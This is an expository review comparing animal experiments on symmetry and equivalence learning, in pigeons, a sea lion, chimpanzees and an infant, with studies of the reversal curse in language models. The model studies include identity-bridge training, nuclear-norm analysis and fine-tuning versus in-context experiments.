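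The order of the pictures also changes in a symmetry test. Experimenters can make location irrelevant by varying it, because red then leads to the same correct choice wherever it appears. They can't vary order this way, because the animal must see the sample first to know which choice is correct. A pigeon may therefore learn "red first, triangle second". If so, a triangle shown first is as unfamiliar to it as a triangle in a new place.

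### Pigeons with and without identity training

Frank and Wasserman (2005) avoided the location problem by showing one picture at a time, always in the same place. The pigeon saw the first picture for ten seconds and, after a gap of 3.5 seconds, the second picture for another ten. On half the trials the pictures belonged together and the pigeon earned food for pecking at the second one. On the other half it got no food whatever it did. A pigeon that has learned the pairs pecks quickly at the second picture when it belongs with the first, and slowly when it doesn't. Psychologists call this procedure successive matching, and measure performance with a ratio:

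pecks at the second picture on rewarded trials ÷ pecks at the second picture on all trials

A pigeon that can't tell the two kinds of trial apart scores about 0.5, and one that pecks only on rewarded trials scores 1.

The pictures were clip art. A pigeon might get food for pecking at a butterfly after a snail, but not for pecking at a plant after a snail. The symmetry test showed the butterfly or the plant first and then the snail, without food. A pigeon with a reverse association should peck at the snail more after the butterfly. Frank and Wasserman ran three experiments, with two pigeons in each:

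| Training | Pigeons showing symmetry |
|---|---|
| Pairs mixed with identity trials for the same pictures | 2 of 2 |
| Pairs only | 0 of 2 |
| Pairs only at first | 0 of 2 |
| The same two pigeons after identity trials were added | 1 of 2 |

Altogether, three of the four pigeons with identity training showed symmetry, and none of the four did without it. These numbers are very small, and the one pigeon that changed in the third experiment had also had more training by then, which might have helped. But Richards had also found no symmetry without identity training in a 1988 test of 20 pigeons, which used successive matching in a single location.

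In a 2007 dissertation, Frank found that seeing each picture in both positions wasn't enough to produce symmetry. A pigeon that learns only the pairs has never seen the butterfly first or the snail second, so identity training might help just by making the test less surprising. To test this, Frank trained pigeons from A to B, from C to A and from B to D. These birds had seen every A picture second and every B picture first, but they still didn't reverse the A-to-B pairs. In another experiment, Frank gave pigeons identity training with C and D pictures, which weren't in the A-to-B pairs. These pigeons didn't reverse the pairs either, so a general habit of matching pictures to themselves isn't enough.

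### How a pigeon might end up with the opposite of symmetry

Urcuioli proposed a theory in 2008 that accounts for these results. It has four assumptions:

1. A picture shown first and the same picture shown second are different stimuli to the pigeon.
2. Pigeons form classes more easily when unrewarded combinations keep appearing among the rewarded ones.
3. The two stimuli in a rewarded trial become members of the same class.
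4. Two classes that share a member merge into one.

Suppose a pigeon earns food for pecking at a triangle after red, and at horizontal lines after green. R1 means red shown first and R2 means red shown second, and G, T and H work the same way for green, the triangle and the horizontal lines. Training creates two classes, [R1, T2] and [G1, H2]. The reverse test shows T1 followed by R2. Neither is in a class yet, so the pigeon has no reason to peck more at red than at green.

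Identity training adds the classes [R1, R2] and [T1, T2]. The class [R1, T2] shares R1 with one of these and T2 with the other, so all three merge into [R1, R2, T1, T2]. T1 and R2 now belong together, so the pigeon should peck at red after the triangle. The same happens with green and the horizontal lines. On this theory, Frank's extra training failed because it never linked each A or B picture shown first to the same picture shown second. The identity training made that link only for C and D.

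The theory's third assumption puts R1 and T2 in a class that has no direction, so it treats them as interchangeable from the start and doesn't explain how a one-way relation becomes a two-way one. On this view, pigeons already have something like symmetry, but the usual test doesn't detect it because swapping the order turns both pictures into different stimuli.

The theory also makes a strange prediction, which makes it more than an after-the-fact explanation. Suppose the pigeon gets oddity training with the colours, earning food for pecking at the second colour only when it *differs* from the first. This creates the classes [R1, G2] and [G1, R2]. If the shapes still have identity training, T1 is linked to T2, T2 to R1, and R1 to G2. After a triangle, the pigeon should therefore peck more at green, even though the triangle's trained partner was red. Urcuioli calls this antisymmetry.

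Each oddity task switches the links over to the other pair once, so two oddity tasks should cancel out and produce ordinary symmetry. Campos, Urcuioli and Swisher (2014), in *Concurrent Identity Training is not Necessary for Associative Symmetry in Successive Matching*, tested that last combination. The full set of predictions and results is:

| Colour training | Shape training | Links from a triangle shown first | Colour the pigeon should peck more | Result |
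|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Identity | T1 – T2 – R1 – R2 | Red | Symmetry in 4 of 7 pigeons |
| Oddity | Identity | T1 – T2 – R1 – G2 | Green | Antisymmetry, but not in every pigeon |
| Identity | Oddity | T1 – H2 – G1 – G2 | Green | Antisymmetry, but not in every pigeon |
| Oddity | Oddity | T1 – H2 – G1 – R2 | Red | Symmetry in 4 of 5 pigeons |

Antisymmetry is better evidence for the theory than symmetry is. Identity training might help for many reasons, such as making the pictures more familiar, but familiarity wouldn't explain why a pigeon prefers the wrong colour. The last row also shows that pigeons can reverse pairs without any identity training.

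Campos and colleagues' pigeons took between 34 and 57 sessions on average to reach the required ratio of 0.80 on each of the three tasks, with 32 trials of each task per session. They then had at least ten more sessions. The researchers mixed eight unrewarded probes into each of eight test sessions. The fifth pigeon also pecked more on the symmetrical probes, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

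The experimenters then retrained the same five birds with one oddity task changed to identity. The theory now predicted antisymmetry, and three of the five showed it, although in one the effect was significant only over the first six of the eight sessions. All three had shown ordinary symmetry in the first experiment. The colour-to-shape pairs had stayed the same, so the change to a different task made these pigeons switch from the right colour to the wrong one. Of the other two birds, one had shown no significant effect the first time either, and the other soon stopped pecking on the probes.

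Five control pigeons learned the same colour-to-shape pairs and colour oddity, but their third task was to match the shapes to two new colours, blue and white. This kept T1 and H1 out of the relevant classes, so the theory predicted no preference either way. Two birds behaved as predicted, but the other three showed antisymmetry. Campos and colleagues noticed that these three had all worked in the same experimental chamber and suggested that its blue may have looked like green and its white like red, in which case the birds were repeating what they had learned in the third task. This explanation could be right, and the birds' pecking rates fit it, but the researchers proposed it only after seeing the results.

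The theory also applies to transitivity. It implies that a pigeon trained from A to B and from B to C can't connect the two pairs, because B is second in one and first in the other. Identity training with B should let the pigeon connect them. Urcuioli shows results from two pigeons that passed a test from A to C after this training, and from two that failed without it. Oddity training with B reversed the preference here too.

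The theory's prediction about reflexivity was less successful. Six pigeons learned to match A pictures to B pictures, B pictures to A pictures, and each B picture to itself. Five of them then matched each A picture to itself, as the theory predicted. But the theory also predicted that pigeons wouldn't do this if their identity training used unrelated C pictures, and two out of four did. They may simply have learned to peck at any picture that repeats.

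### Where identity training fails

Identity training hasn't reliably produced symmetry when the animal chooses between two pictures. Sidman and colleagues' monkeys had matched lines to lines and colours to colours, and still failed the symmetry test. Lionello-DeNolf and Urcuioli later made location irrelevant for their pigeons, then added identity training, and again found no symmetry. Navarro and Wasserman find this surprising, since identity training should help an animal connect the different versions of a picture in a choice task too. One of the exceptions is a chimpanzee that Tomonaga and colleagues tested in 1991, after training that mixed identity pairs with other pairs. It got about 75% of 24 reversed trials right, including all of the first eight. The other two chimpanzees in the study were at chance.

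Urcuioli's second assumption offers an explanation. In successive matching, half the trials remain unrewarded however well the pigeon learns, so it keeps seeing which pictures don't belong together. In a choice task, it makes fewer mistakes as it learns, so it rarely experiences a wrong pair. Experimenters later tested this by having every A-to-B trial in successive matching end in food, either for pecking or for holding back. Only one of four pigeons showed symmetry. This fits the assumption, but four pigeons are too few to settle it.

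Almost all the successful experiments with this procedure come from two laboratories. FORRT's *Associative Symmetry, Antisymmetry, and a Theory of Pigeons' Equivalence‐Class Formation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat Urcuioli's 2008 findings. Urcuioli and Swisher (2012) succeeded. Prichard and colleagues (2015), who used rats and smells instead of pigeons and pictures, found untrained identity matching but no symmetry. This failure may be due to the rats or the smells rather than a flaw in the theory, which Urcuioli proposed for pigeons.

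The theory doesn't seem to describe people either. It predicts that one identity task and one oddity task together should produce antisymmetry, but the participants who were given this combination by Beurms and colleagues reversed the pairs in the ordinary way. People presumably recognise a picture as the same whether it comes first or second, without training.

### Why identity training can change what a model learns

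A language model could have a similar difficulty if it represents "Alice" in a question separately from "Alice" as an answer. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked out when training on "Alice to Alice" and "Bob to Bob" would create a link from Bob to Alice. They call these additions an identity bridge. They took the idea from Lin and colleagues, who used it in 2025 to help models combine two separately learned facts.

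Ma and colleagues started with a very small transformer with one layer. It takes a name and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband", and scores every possible answer. What it learns can be written as a matrix with a column for each input and a row for each output. Each entry is the amount that the column's input adds to the score of the row's output.

Many matrices would answer all the training questions correctly. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and under the conditions Ma and colleagues assume, these steps lead towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in each of its independent directions. Minimising this norm therefore tends to produce matrices with repeated patterns.

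A simplified case with one pair shows what difference this makes. Suppose the model trains only from A to B, and x stands for the reverse link from B to A:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0 | x |
| Output B | 1 | 0 |

The singular values are 1 and |x|, so the nuclear norm is 1 + |x|. It is smallest when x = 0, which means that no reverse link forms. Now add identity training, which requires A to lead to A and B to lead to B:

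| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Output A | 1 | x |
| Output B | 1 | 1 |

For a matrix of this size, the nuclear norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant. The squared entries add up to 3 + x² and the determinant is 1 − x. When x is no greater than 1, this gives:

nuclear norm = √(3 + x² + 2(1 − x)) = √((x − 1)² + 4)

Without a reverse link (x = 0), the norm is √5 (about 2.24). With a reverse link as strong as the forward one (x = 1), it falls to 2. If x is greater than 1, the norm is x + 1, so it rises again. The norm is therefore smallest when x is exactly 1, although the model was never trained from B to A.

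When x = 1, the two columns are identical, and the model treats A and B alike as inputs. Identity training has made grouping A and B simpler than separating them. The model then uses the relation to help decide whether to answer A or B.

This example holds the trained links at 1 and leaves out the relations and all the other couples, whereas Ma and colleagues' theorems include the relations and cover two or more couples. When asked for Bob's wife, the model gives all the wives the same score if it was trained on "husband" alone, but gives Alice the highest score if it was also trained on identity.

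The proof needs some strong assumptions:

- The model pays equal attention to the name and the relation, and can't learn to do otherwise.
- Each name has its own separate code, with nothing in common with the others.
- The code for "wife" is exactly the negative of the code for "husband", and the code for the identity relation is zero.
- The internal dimension of the model is large enough for the matrix to take any form.
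- Training uses sufficiently small steps, gets the loss below a certain level, and continues towards its limit.
- There is only one matrix with the smallest norm.

The third assumption gives the model the inverse relation in advance, which a real model would have to learn. But this can't fully explain the model's success, since the model without identity training had the same advantage and still couldn't tell the wives apart. Ma and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on ten pairs. It learned all ten reversals with identity training, but without that training its ranking of the correct answers barely changed.

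### The same calculation with oddity training

The matrix and Urcuioli's theory both use identity training. The matrix also has separate places for A as an input and A as an output, much as the theory separates red shown first from red shown second. If the two are really similar, the matrix should produce antisymmetry after one oddity task, as the theory predicts.

To check this, the simplified matrix can be extended to Urcuioli's two colours and two shapes. The trained links stay at 1, and an oddity task links red to green and green to red. The nuclear norm then depends on which reverse links the matrix contains:

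| Extra training | No reverse links | Reverse links to the trained partners | Reverse links to the wrong partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identity tasks | 4.47 | 4.00 | 4.83 |
| One identity and one oddity task | 4.47 | 4.83 | 4.00 |
| Two oddity tasks | 4.47 | 4.00 | 4.83 |

The smallest norm in each row matches Urcuioli's prediction. One oddity task favours the wrong partner, and a second cancels that effect. This pattern follows from the mathematics of the simplified matrix, and neither research group reported it as a finding. Training a one-layer transformer on mismatched identities would be an easy way to test it.

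This result shows that the pigeons' odd behaviour requires neither language nor an understanding of what "the same" means. Any learner that links two things because they share a third would tend to produce this pattern, whatever its internal mechanism, so the result is not evidence that pigeons and transformers learn in the same way.

### Identity sentences in a real language model

Ma and colleagues then tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion parameters and is tiny by current standards. They took real first names and paired them at random to make 100 married couples. For each couple, the model trained on short questions and answers that amounted to three statements:

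- The name of Alice's husband is Bob. (The model saw this six times.)
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

In the test, the model had to answer reverse questions, such as who the wife of Bob is. After training only on statements like "The husband of Alice is Bob", it got almost none of them right. After training on all three kinds of statement, it got nearly 50% right, and it did about as well on invented parents and children. Guessing among the 100 wives would get 1% right.

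In the most obvious version of the method, the second statement was "The name of Alice is Alice", and the model never learned the reverse relation. By the end of training, it answered about 60% of the questions by copying the name in the question, for example by saying that Bob's wife was Bob. In the successful version, the model also copied nearly every time within a few training steps, but this fell to about 10% over the first 200 steps as it began to learn the right answers. Copying then slowly increased again, and Ma and colleagues blame it for the gap between 50% and 100%.

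Repeating the forward fact also made a big difference. Ma and colleagues think that most of the learning should come from the statement with new information, and that the identity statements should only influence what the model does with that information.

Results also depended on the length of the names, measured in tokens:

| Type of name | Example | Reverse questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
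| One token | 34 | Nearly 100% |
| Two tokens | Sophia | About 50% |
| Three tokens | Catalina | About 10% |

The one-token names were numbers, so they differed from the others in more than length. Still, the theorem treats each name as a single unit, and the method works best when names are single units. Most real people's full names take several tokens, so the method would probably do much worse on facts about real people.

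The score also depended on weight decay, which pulls the model's weights towards zero during training. Ma and colleagues expected it to help because it also tends to keep the nuclear norm small. The model got 12% of the reverse questions right with a weight decay of 0.15, 55% with 0.30 and 33% with 0.45. The low score at 0.15 gives their explanation some support. But they also chose the settings that worked best, so the method might score lower on new facts with ordinary settings.

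### Is it really identity training?

"The name of Alice is Alice" contains no information about marriage. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" also adds no new fact about the couple, but like the test, it uses the relation "wife" and has Alice as the answer. Training on "The husband of Alice is Bob" does neither. Training the model to predict the source may be an important part of any solution, whether or not the sentence expresses an identity.

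Ma and colleagues explain the success differently. They compare it to telling a model that one man lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, and that another man lives in Japan. The model may conclude that the second man also speaks Japanese, because both men live in Japan. In the marriage example, "Alice's husband" and "Bob" share the name Bob. The model also learns that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice, so it may conclude that the wife of "Bob" is Alice too. Ma and colleagues prove that, with suitable codes for the relations, the original reversal problem is the same as this one for the one-layer transformer.

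The two versions were clearly not equivalent for Llama, since only one worked. If the model has learned that "Alice's husband" means Bob, then training on "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" comes close to training the reverse fact, with a description in place of Bob's name. The model still has to carry the answer over from the description to the name, and no training sentence gives "Bob" and has "Alice" as the answer. So the result is closer to symmetry than a result from training directly on "The wife of Bob is Alice" would be. But it's misleading to say that matching each name to itself produced this result.

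Several controls would help to separate these explanations. The researchers could leave out "The name of Bob is Bob", or keep it and replace "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" with a sentence that ends with Alice but doesn't mention a wife. They could also adapt Frank's control by using identity sentences about people outside the 100 couples. If those sentences worked just as well, the benefit would have to come from something more general than connecting two versions of the same name.

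Frank and Wasserman's pigeons needed less help than Llama in one respect, because they reversed their pairs after plain identity training, without anything like "the wife of Alice's husband". On the other hand, they needed identity trials that used the same pictures as the pairs. Most pigeons also didn't reverse when they had to choose between two answers, while Llama had to produce the name without any choices.

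The two kinds of learner are more alike in how they combine separate facts. Urcuioli's pigeons learned A to B and B to C, but joined them only after identity training with B. Ma and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues' identity sentences likewise enabled a model to combine two facts it had been trained on separately. In both cases, the shared item ended one relation and began another, and extra training that linked this item to itself helped the learner get from one relation to the next. The experiments were separate and the learners very different, so the similar results don't establish a shared mechanism.

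## Does practice with many reversible pairs teach symmetry?

In multiple-exemplar training, psychologists train some pairs in both directions, then test whether the learner can reverse other pairs without training. Sidman and colleagues suspected in 1982 that their monkeys had failed for lack of such experience, and relational frame theorists regard it as the source of symmetry. A sea lion that had practised reversing some pairs went on to reverse others she had learned in only one direction. Researchers have given language models more than a thousand times as many examples, but the models usually still failed to reverse new facts.

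### Rio and the thirty sets of shapes

Schusterman and Kastak (1993) trained Rio, a seven-year-old female, in *A California Sea Lion (Zalophus Californianus) is Capable of Forming Equivalence Relations*. They divided 90 silhouettes into 30 sets of three, labelled A, B and C. In one set, A was a crab, B a tulip and C a radio. In every set, Rio first learned to choose B after seeing A.

The experimenters then showed her B and let her choose A, starting with six of the sets. To pass a set, she had to get the first trial right and make no more than one error. She passed three of the six, which is what guessing would produce. They trained her on these reversals until she was accurate, then tested her on six more sets, and she passed five. Next, she learned to choose C after B in all 30 sets and took three further tests.

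Rio earned a reward for correct choices during the tests, so on later trials she could have been learning the answers. Her first trials don't have this problem:

| Test | Correct on the first trial | Probability of doing at least this well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| B to A, first six sets | 3 of 6 | 66% |
| B to A, next six sets | 5 of 6 | 11% |
| C to B, the same twelve sets | 11 of 12 | 0.3% |
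| A to C, the same twelve sets | 11 of 12 | 0.3% |
| C to A, the other eighteen sets | 16 of 18 | 0.07% |

The improvement from three to five is weak evidence by itself. The C-to-B result is much stronger, although she passed only ten of those twelve sets under the stricter rule. By then she had received rewards for reversing A-to-B pairs from all twelve sets, but had never reversed a B-to-C pair.

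The last test is the most impressive. Schusterman and Kastak had kept those 18 sets out of every earlier test, so Rio knew them only in the forward direction and needed both symmetry and transitivity to get from the radio to the crab.

Schusterman and Kastak concluded that equivalence doesn't depend on language but may be a prerequisite for it. According to UC Santa Cruz, Schusterman thought that sea lions need such skills in the wild, where a pup has to recognise its mother by sight, smell and sound and connect the three. If so, Rio may have had plenty of practice with two-way relations before the experiment. The experiment also had no second sea lion that learned the same pairs without practice at reversing them, so it can't show how much the reversal practice contributed.

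### A rule, or less attention to position?

Practice at reversing pairs gives an animal examples of a rule, that if B goes with A then A goes with B, but it also shows the animal familiar pictures in new places and in a new order. Rio may have learned no rule. The practice may only have stopped her from treating "tulip as a choice" and "tulip as a sample" as different things, so that she could use associations she already had.

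The 18 reserved sets rule out the simplest version of this explanation. In those sets, every A had been only a sample and every C only a choice, so Rio had no chance to get used to these shapes in their new roles. She could still have learned from the other sets that a shape's role doesn't matter, but that would look much like learning the rule.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by rewarding mismatched reversals during practice. The sea lion would see all the practice shapes in both roles, but the examples would contradict the rule. If she still reversed new pairs in the ordinary way, the benefit would have to come from seeing the shapes change roles.

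Kastak, Schusterman and Kastak took another approach in 2001 with Rio and a second sea lion. They rewarded the animals for choosing stimuli from one class over stimuli from another, then repeatedly switched which class earned the reward. Afterwards, both sea lions could match members of the same class to each other without training in those matches. After learning to match new stimuli to some members of a class, they also matched those stimuli to the remaining members.

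The classes formed only when each had its own kind of reward, and they deteriorated when both had the same one. This fits Sidman's view that the reward can become part of a class and help maintain it. It also suggests that sea lions can learn equivalence without practising individual pairs in both directions, since belonging to the same class has no direction.

### Chimpanzees and pigeons

Other animals have benefited less. Yamamoto and Asano (1995) taught a chimpanzee several sets of pairs and tested one reversal at a time. Whenever she failed one, they trained it before testing the next. After several rounds, she got 80% of the trials right on a reversal she had not practised, where chance was 33%. But when they tried again with new stimuli, she was back at chance.

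A single success like this is hard to interpret. A capuchin monkey tested by Santos and colleagues (2003) reversed its first pairs perfectly, then scored at or below chance on three tests with new stimuli. The first test alone would have looked like clear evidence of symmetry. Rio's result is more convincing because she kept succeeding with new sets.

In their 2002 study, Lionello-DeNolf and Urcuioli also trained pigeons on A to B, C to A and B to D, so the birds saw the A and B stimuli both as samples and as choices. The experimenters tested B to A, trained it if the birds failed, and then did the same with A to C before testing D to B. The pigeons stayed at chance on every new reversal, and they learned no faster when rewarded for the symmetrical choices than when rewarded for the opposite ones. They had practised on only two sets of reversals by the final test, whereas Rio had practised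 on six before she showed any sign of improvement.

Velasco and colleagues had slightly more success in *Associative Symmetry by Pigeons After Few-Exemplar Training* (2010). Four pigeons learned two sets of pairs, A to B and C to D. The experimenters then rewarded the birds for reversing half of these pairs. To check whether the birds were simply learning during the test, the experimenters also rewarded new combinations of the remaining stimuli that were not reversals. The pigeons started at chance on both. After training on all these combinations, they took a second test in which the two halves swapped roles. One pigeon now showed clear symmetry, two showed weak signs of it and one showed none.

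The pigeons in this experiment practiced with as many combinations that broke the rule as followed it, so they had little reason to conclude that pairs are generally reversible. But they had seen every stimulus in both roles and learned to tell the stimuli apart in each. The successful bird is therefore better evidence for the less ambitious explanation of Rio's success. The evidence is still weak, because only one of the four pigeons produced a clear result.

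In her later review, Lionello‐DeNolf reports that many studies combined multiple-exemplar training with other changes to the procedure, so it is hard to know what helped the animals that did succeed.

### A child of fifteen months

In *The Role of Multiple-Exemplar Training and Naming in Establishing Derived Equivalence in an Infant*, Luciano, Gómez Becerra and Rodríguez Valverde (2007) tried the method with Gloria, a child almost 16 months old. At the start, after an adult showed her an object and then named it, she could not pick it out by name.

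Gloria practised this for a month with ten objects, sometimes choosing immediately and sometimes after a delay. Then, in a test with six new objects, she chose correctly three hours after hearing their names, although she still did not say the names of new objects herself. At 19 months, she also passed an equivalence test with visual stimuli, again before she had shown that she could name things in Horne and Lowe's sense.

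Relational frame theory predicts this result, while naming theory has trouble explaining it. But Gloria was also a month older at the second test, at an age when children learn words quickly, and the study had no untrained child to compare her with. Her failure at the start also conflicts with Imai and colleagues' report that eight-month-olds reverse new associations at once. The two findings could both be right if Gloria could already reverse associations and the practice helped her remember the names or choose among the objects.

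### Thousands of examples for language models

Berglund and colleagues' third set of facts was a form of multiple-exemplar training. It contained 30 facts, each worded 30 ways in one order and 30 ways in the other, and made up half the training text. They assumed that pretraining had already included many facts in both orders, but added this set in case the models processed invented facts differently. The models still did not reverse the facts that appeared in only one order, even when the third set was expanded to 100 facts.

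Berglund and colleagues' experiment with instructions had many more examples. Of its 1,100 instructions, 1,000 came with a demonstration of the question followed by the right answer. They tested the model on the other 100. When the instructions put the answer before the question, accuracy fluctuated during training and never settled at a higher level.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, took this much further with a dataset called Simple Reversals. It has 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. For example, the reversal of "X contains Y" is "Y subset_of X". Training included all 20,000 forward statements and 19,800 of the reversed ones, so 99% of the facts appeared in both directions. Random words before and after the statements made the training texts more varied. One text in eight contained forward and reversed statements together.

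Lampinen and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on this material by next-token prediction. It recalled the forward statements when they appeared after unfamiliar random words, and it could reverse a statement given in its prompt. Without the forward statement in the prompt, it got almost none of the 200 missing reversals right in each of four training runs. Larger batches, which gave the model more text at each training step, did not solve the problem.

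Coda-Forno and colleagues got the same result from next-token training on this dataset, although masked training succeeded. Gemma-3 4B also failed after ordinary training in their experiment with nonsense comparisons, even though the training text included the reverse of 40% of the forward sentences.

Lack of experience with the entities in both roles can't explain the models' failure on Simple Reversals. With 1,000 entities and 19,800 reversed statements, each entity was the answer to about 20 reversed statements on average. A pigeon in a symmetry test may be seeing a picture as a choice for the first time, whereas the transformer had already produced nearly every answer it needed in response to other questions.

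### Entities without names

The same kind of practice did generalise in an experiment by Wang and Sun. They trained standard transformers, with one to 18 layers, on two separate groups of entities linked by six relations and their inverses. The training data included every fact about the larger group in both directions, but each fact about the smaller group in only one. They tested the models on the missing direction.

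Each of these entities had its own code, a list of numbers that the model could adjust during training, instead of a name made of words or letters. The model answered by choosing among the codes of all the entities and relations. Wang and Sun scored the answers by mean reciprocal rank. A question earns 1 if the model ranks the right answer first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and these scores are averaged over all questions. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98, depending on the number of entities and layers.

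Even with only 2,500 entities in the larger group, no score fell below 0.81. The models trained for up to three million steps, and Wang and Sun report each model's best test score from any point in training, which makes the results look slightly better than they would in ordinary use. But this selection could hardly account for scores this high.

Wang and Sun then gave the entities two-part names, like a first name and a surname, with each part shared by ten entities. In the larger group, which had 50,000 entities, the models got 0.0% of the reversals right, whatever the number of layers, although they had scored about 0.95 with a group of this size without names. They failed even when they used the same codes for reading and writing the parts of a name.

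This is the clearest evidence that next-token transformers can learn symmetry from examples. But the ability is fragile, since a change that would hardly affect a person's performance removed it completely.

Some apparent successes can be explained more simply, as guesses based on similar entities. Lampinen and colleagues also trained a model on facts about a hierarchy of categories, then tested it on missing facts with 64 possible answers. It did fairly well on reversals when similar entities had similar properties. A model that has never read that eagles have wings can guess it from what it knows about other birds. The model's score fell when the researchers chose wrong answers closely related to the right one, which made such guesses less helpful.

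### Why did a few examples help Rio?

Rio's experiment and the language-model experiments had little in common except the idea behind them, so any explanation of their different results is tentative. A shortage of examples may explain the pigeons' failure. Katz and Wright found in 2006 that pigeons learned a general concept of "same" and "different" only after training with about 256 sets of stimuli, far more than the two sets of reversals in the 2002 experiment. A shortage of examples does not explain the models' failure, because one transformer failed with 19,800 examples while Wang and Sun's succeeded with far fewer. A lack of variety also seems an unlikely explanation, since Wang and Sun used six relations and Simple Reversals has 20.

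The training objective is a more promising explanation. A model can reach a low loss on thousands of reversed statements by memorising each one separately. It doesn't have to connect "Y subset_of X" with "X contains Y" unless both are in the same text. In that case, reversing the first statement makes the second easier to predict, and Lampinen and colleagues' model did learn to do this.

Berglund and colleagues suggest why the connection still doesn't form. Training on "A is B" may change the model's representation of A to include information about B. Adding information about A to the representation of B would also be sensible, but it wouldn't help the model predict B from A, which is all that the sentence trains. Examples of other facts in both orders don't remove this limitation.

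Rio could also have memorised her practice pairs, but she learned all the A-to-B pairs first and was taught the reversals later, in groups. A habit of reversing would therefore have earned her a reward the first time she saw each new reversal. The language-model experiments put both directions in the same training set. Teaching a model every forward fact first, then introducing the reversals in small groups with little repetition, would show whether the order of Rio's training mattered.

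Another possibility is that the models in the failed experiments could not represent the two directions in a way that would let them learn a general rule. Wang and Sun think that a transformer forms one representation of a person when it reads the name and a different one when it is about to produce the name, so it has no single representation of Mary Stone to which a rule about husbands and wives could apply. Giving each entity its own code makes it much easier to connect the two representations, and in their experiments this was enough for practice with some entities to help with others. Their account resembles Urcuioli's theory that pigeons treat a picture shown first and the same picture shown second as different stimuli. If they are right, the two explanations of Rio's success are compatible, because a learner might have to recognise an item in both roles before examples of reversal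 could teach it anything general.

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a general "reverse this" operation inside models that had learned to answer reverse questions through masked training. They represented each fact as a list of numbers taken from the model's internal activity, and subtracted the reversed fact's list from the original's. If the model used one standard operation to reverse facts, these differences should have had something in common. But a simple classifier could not distinguish them from the differences between a fact and certain other facts. In the model that predicted one token at a time, the classifier failed even when those other facts were unrelated to the original.

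The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so it may have missed a more complicated operation. Still, the result suggests that these models had stored the reversed facts as separate memories. A model can therefore get nearly every reverse question right without having learned that facts are reversible.

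## Is reversal easier when the original pairing can be recalled?

Models that can't reverse a fact they learned in training can usually reverse it when the original statement is in the prompt. The failure therefore depends on whether the model gets the fact from training or from the prompt, and something similar may be true of people. Someone who remembers reading that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can use that memory to answer the reverse question, even without a direct link from the title to the name.

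### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts in two ways. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of texts, or left its weights alone and put the whole set into the prompt before the question. (For the largest set, they used only one text in eight, because the texts repeated each other and long prompts confused the model.)

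One set was Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. For the celebrities in the test, the name always came before the description. The researchers then gave the model a description and compared the probabilities it assigned to the right name and three wrong ones. The question didn't list the four names, so the model couldn't easily recall the description that went with each name and compare it with the one given.

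With the training text in the prompt, the model chose the right name almost every time. After fine-tuning, it almost never did, although guessing would be right 25% of the time. It scored below chance because the wrong answers included other celebrities from the training text, whose facts had appeared in both orders, and the model always favoured names it had been trained to produce. This bias could have hidden a weak link to the right name. A fairer test would use four names that had only come first in the training text, but the advantage of the prompt is far too large for this bias to explain.

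Having the text in the prompt helped less with other material. In a set of 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". It did better with the text in the prompt than without it, but not nearly as well as with the celebrities. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, its accuracy with the prompt also fell considerably. So a model may be unable to use a statement in its prompt, especially when the statement is one of thousands and is made up of nonsense words.

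Fine-tuning also did better on some material than Berglund and colleagues' results would suggest. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. After fine-tuning on these articles, the model scored above chance on reversed facts. It could have inferred the answers from related facts in the articles. For example, a model trained on the statements that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings might connect eagles with birds even if it can't reverse the first statement. Putting the articles in the prompt still gave better results than fine-tuning.

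All these results come from Gemini 1.5 models, which are now old. On some other tests, such as combining two statements, a smaller version, Flash-8B, did worse with the text in the prompt than after fine-tuning. The advantage of putting the text in the prompt therefore depends on how well a model can use it.

### Having a model write the reversals

Lampinen and colleagues used models' ability to reverse what they read to improve the training text. They asked a language model to write out what followed from each sentence, then added its answers to the text for fine-tuning. The instructions included examples of reversal, such as "Engineering is simpler than science" implying "Science is more complex than engineering". In a second version, they showed the model all the training texts and asked it to write out what followed from one of them, which also let it combine facts from different texts.

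After fine-tuning on the expanded text, Gemini answered almost all the reverse questions about celebrities correctly. On the nonsense comparisons, it did better than when it had the original text in the prompt. For the articles, it improved even on questions that were reworded but not reversed.

The researchers got better results when they split the expanded texts into separate sentences for training. They suggest that a model learns little from a sentence it can already predict from the previous one, as when "zax are shorter than trillips" comes directly after "trillips are taller than zax".

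The fine-tuned model had been trained to go from B to A, so its success doesn't count as symmetry. But no person had to write the reversed facts. If we count the writing and the second round of training as parts of a single learner, that learner turned one-way facts into two-way knowledge by itself, once it had been shown what a reversal looks like. Chartier and Rey think human adults do something similar when they silently repeat the names of a pair.

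The method is limited in practice because someone has to decide in advance which consequences are worth writing out. Every text has very many consequences, and most will never be useful.

### Learning things that are not yet useful

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues explain the difference between prompt and weights by comparing it to a classic finding about rats. In experiments that Blodgett began in 1929 and Tolman later developed, rats explored a maze when they were neither hungry nor thirsty, and ignored any food or water they passed. When the experimenters later returned them to the maze hungry or thirsty, the rats rushed to the right place. They had learned something they had no use for at the time, which psychologists call latent learning.

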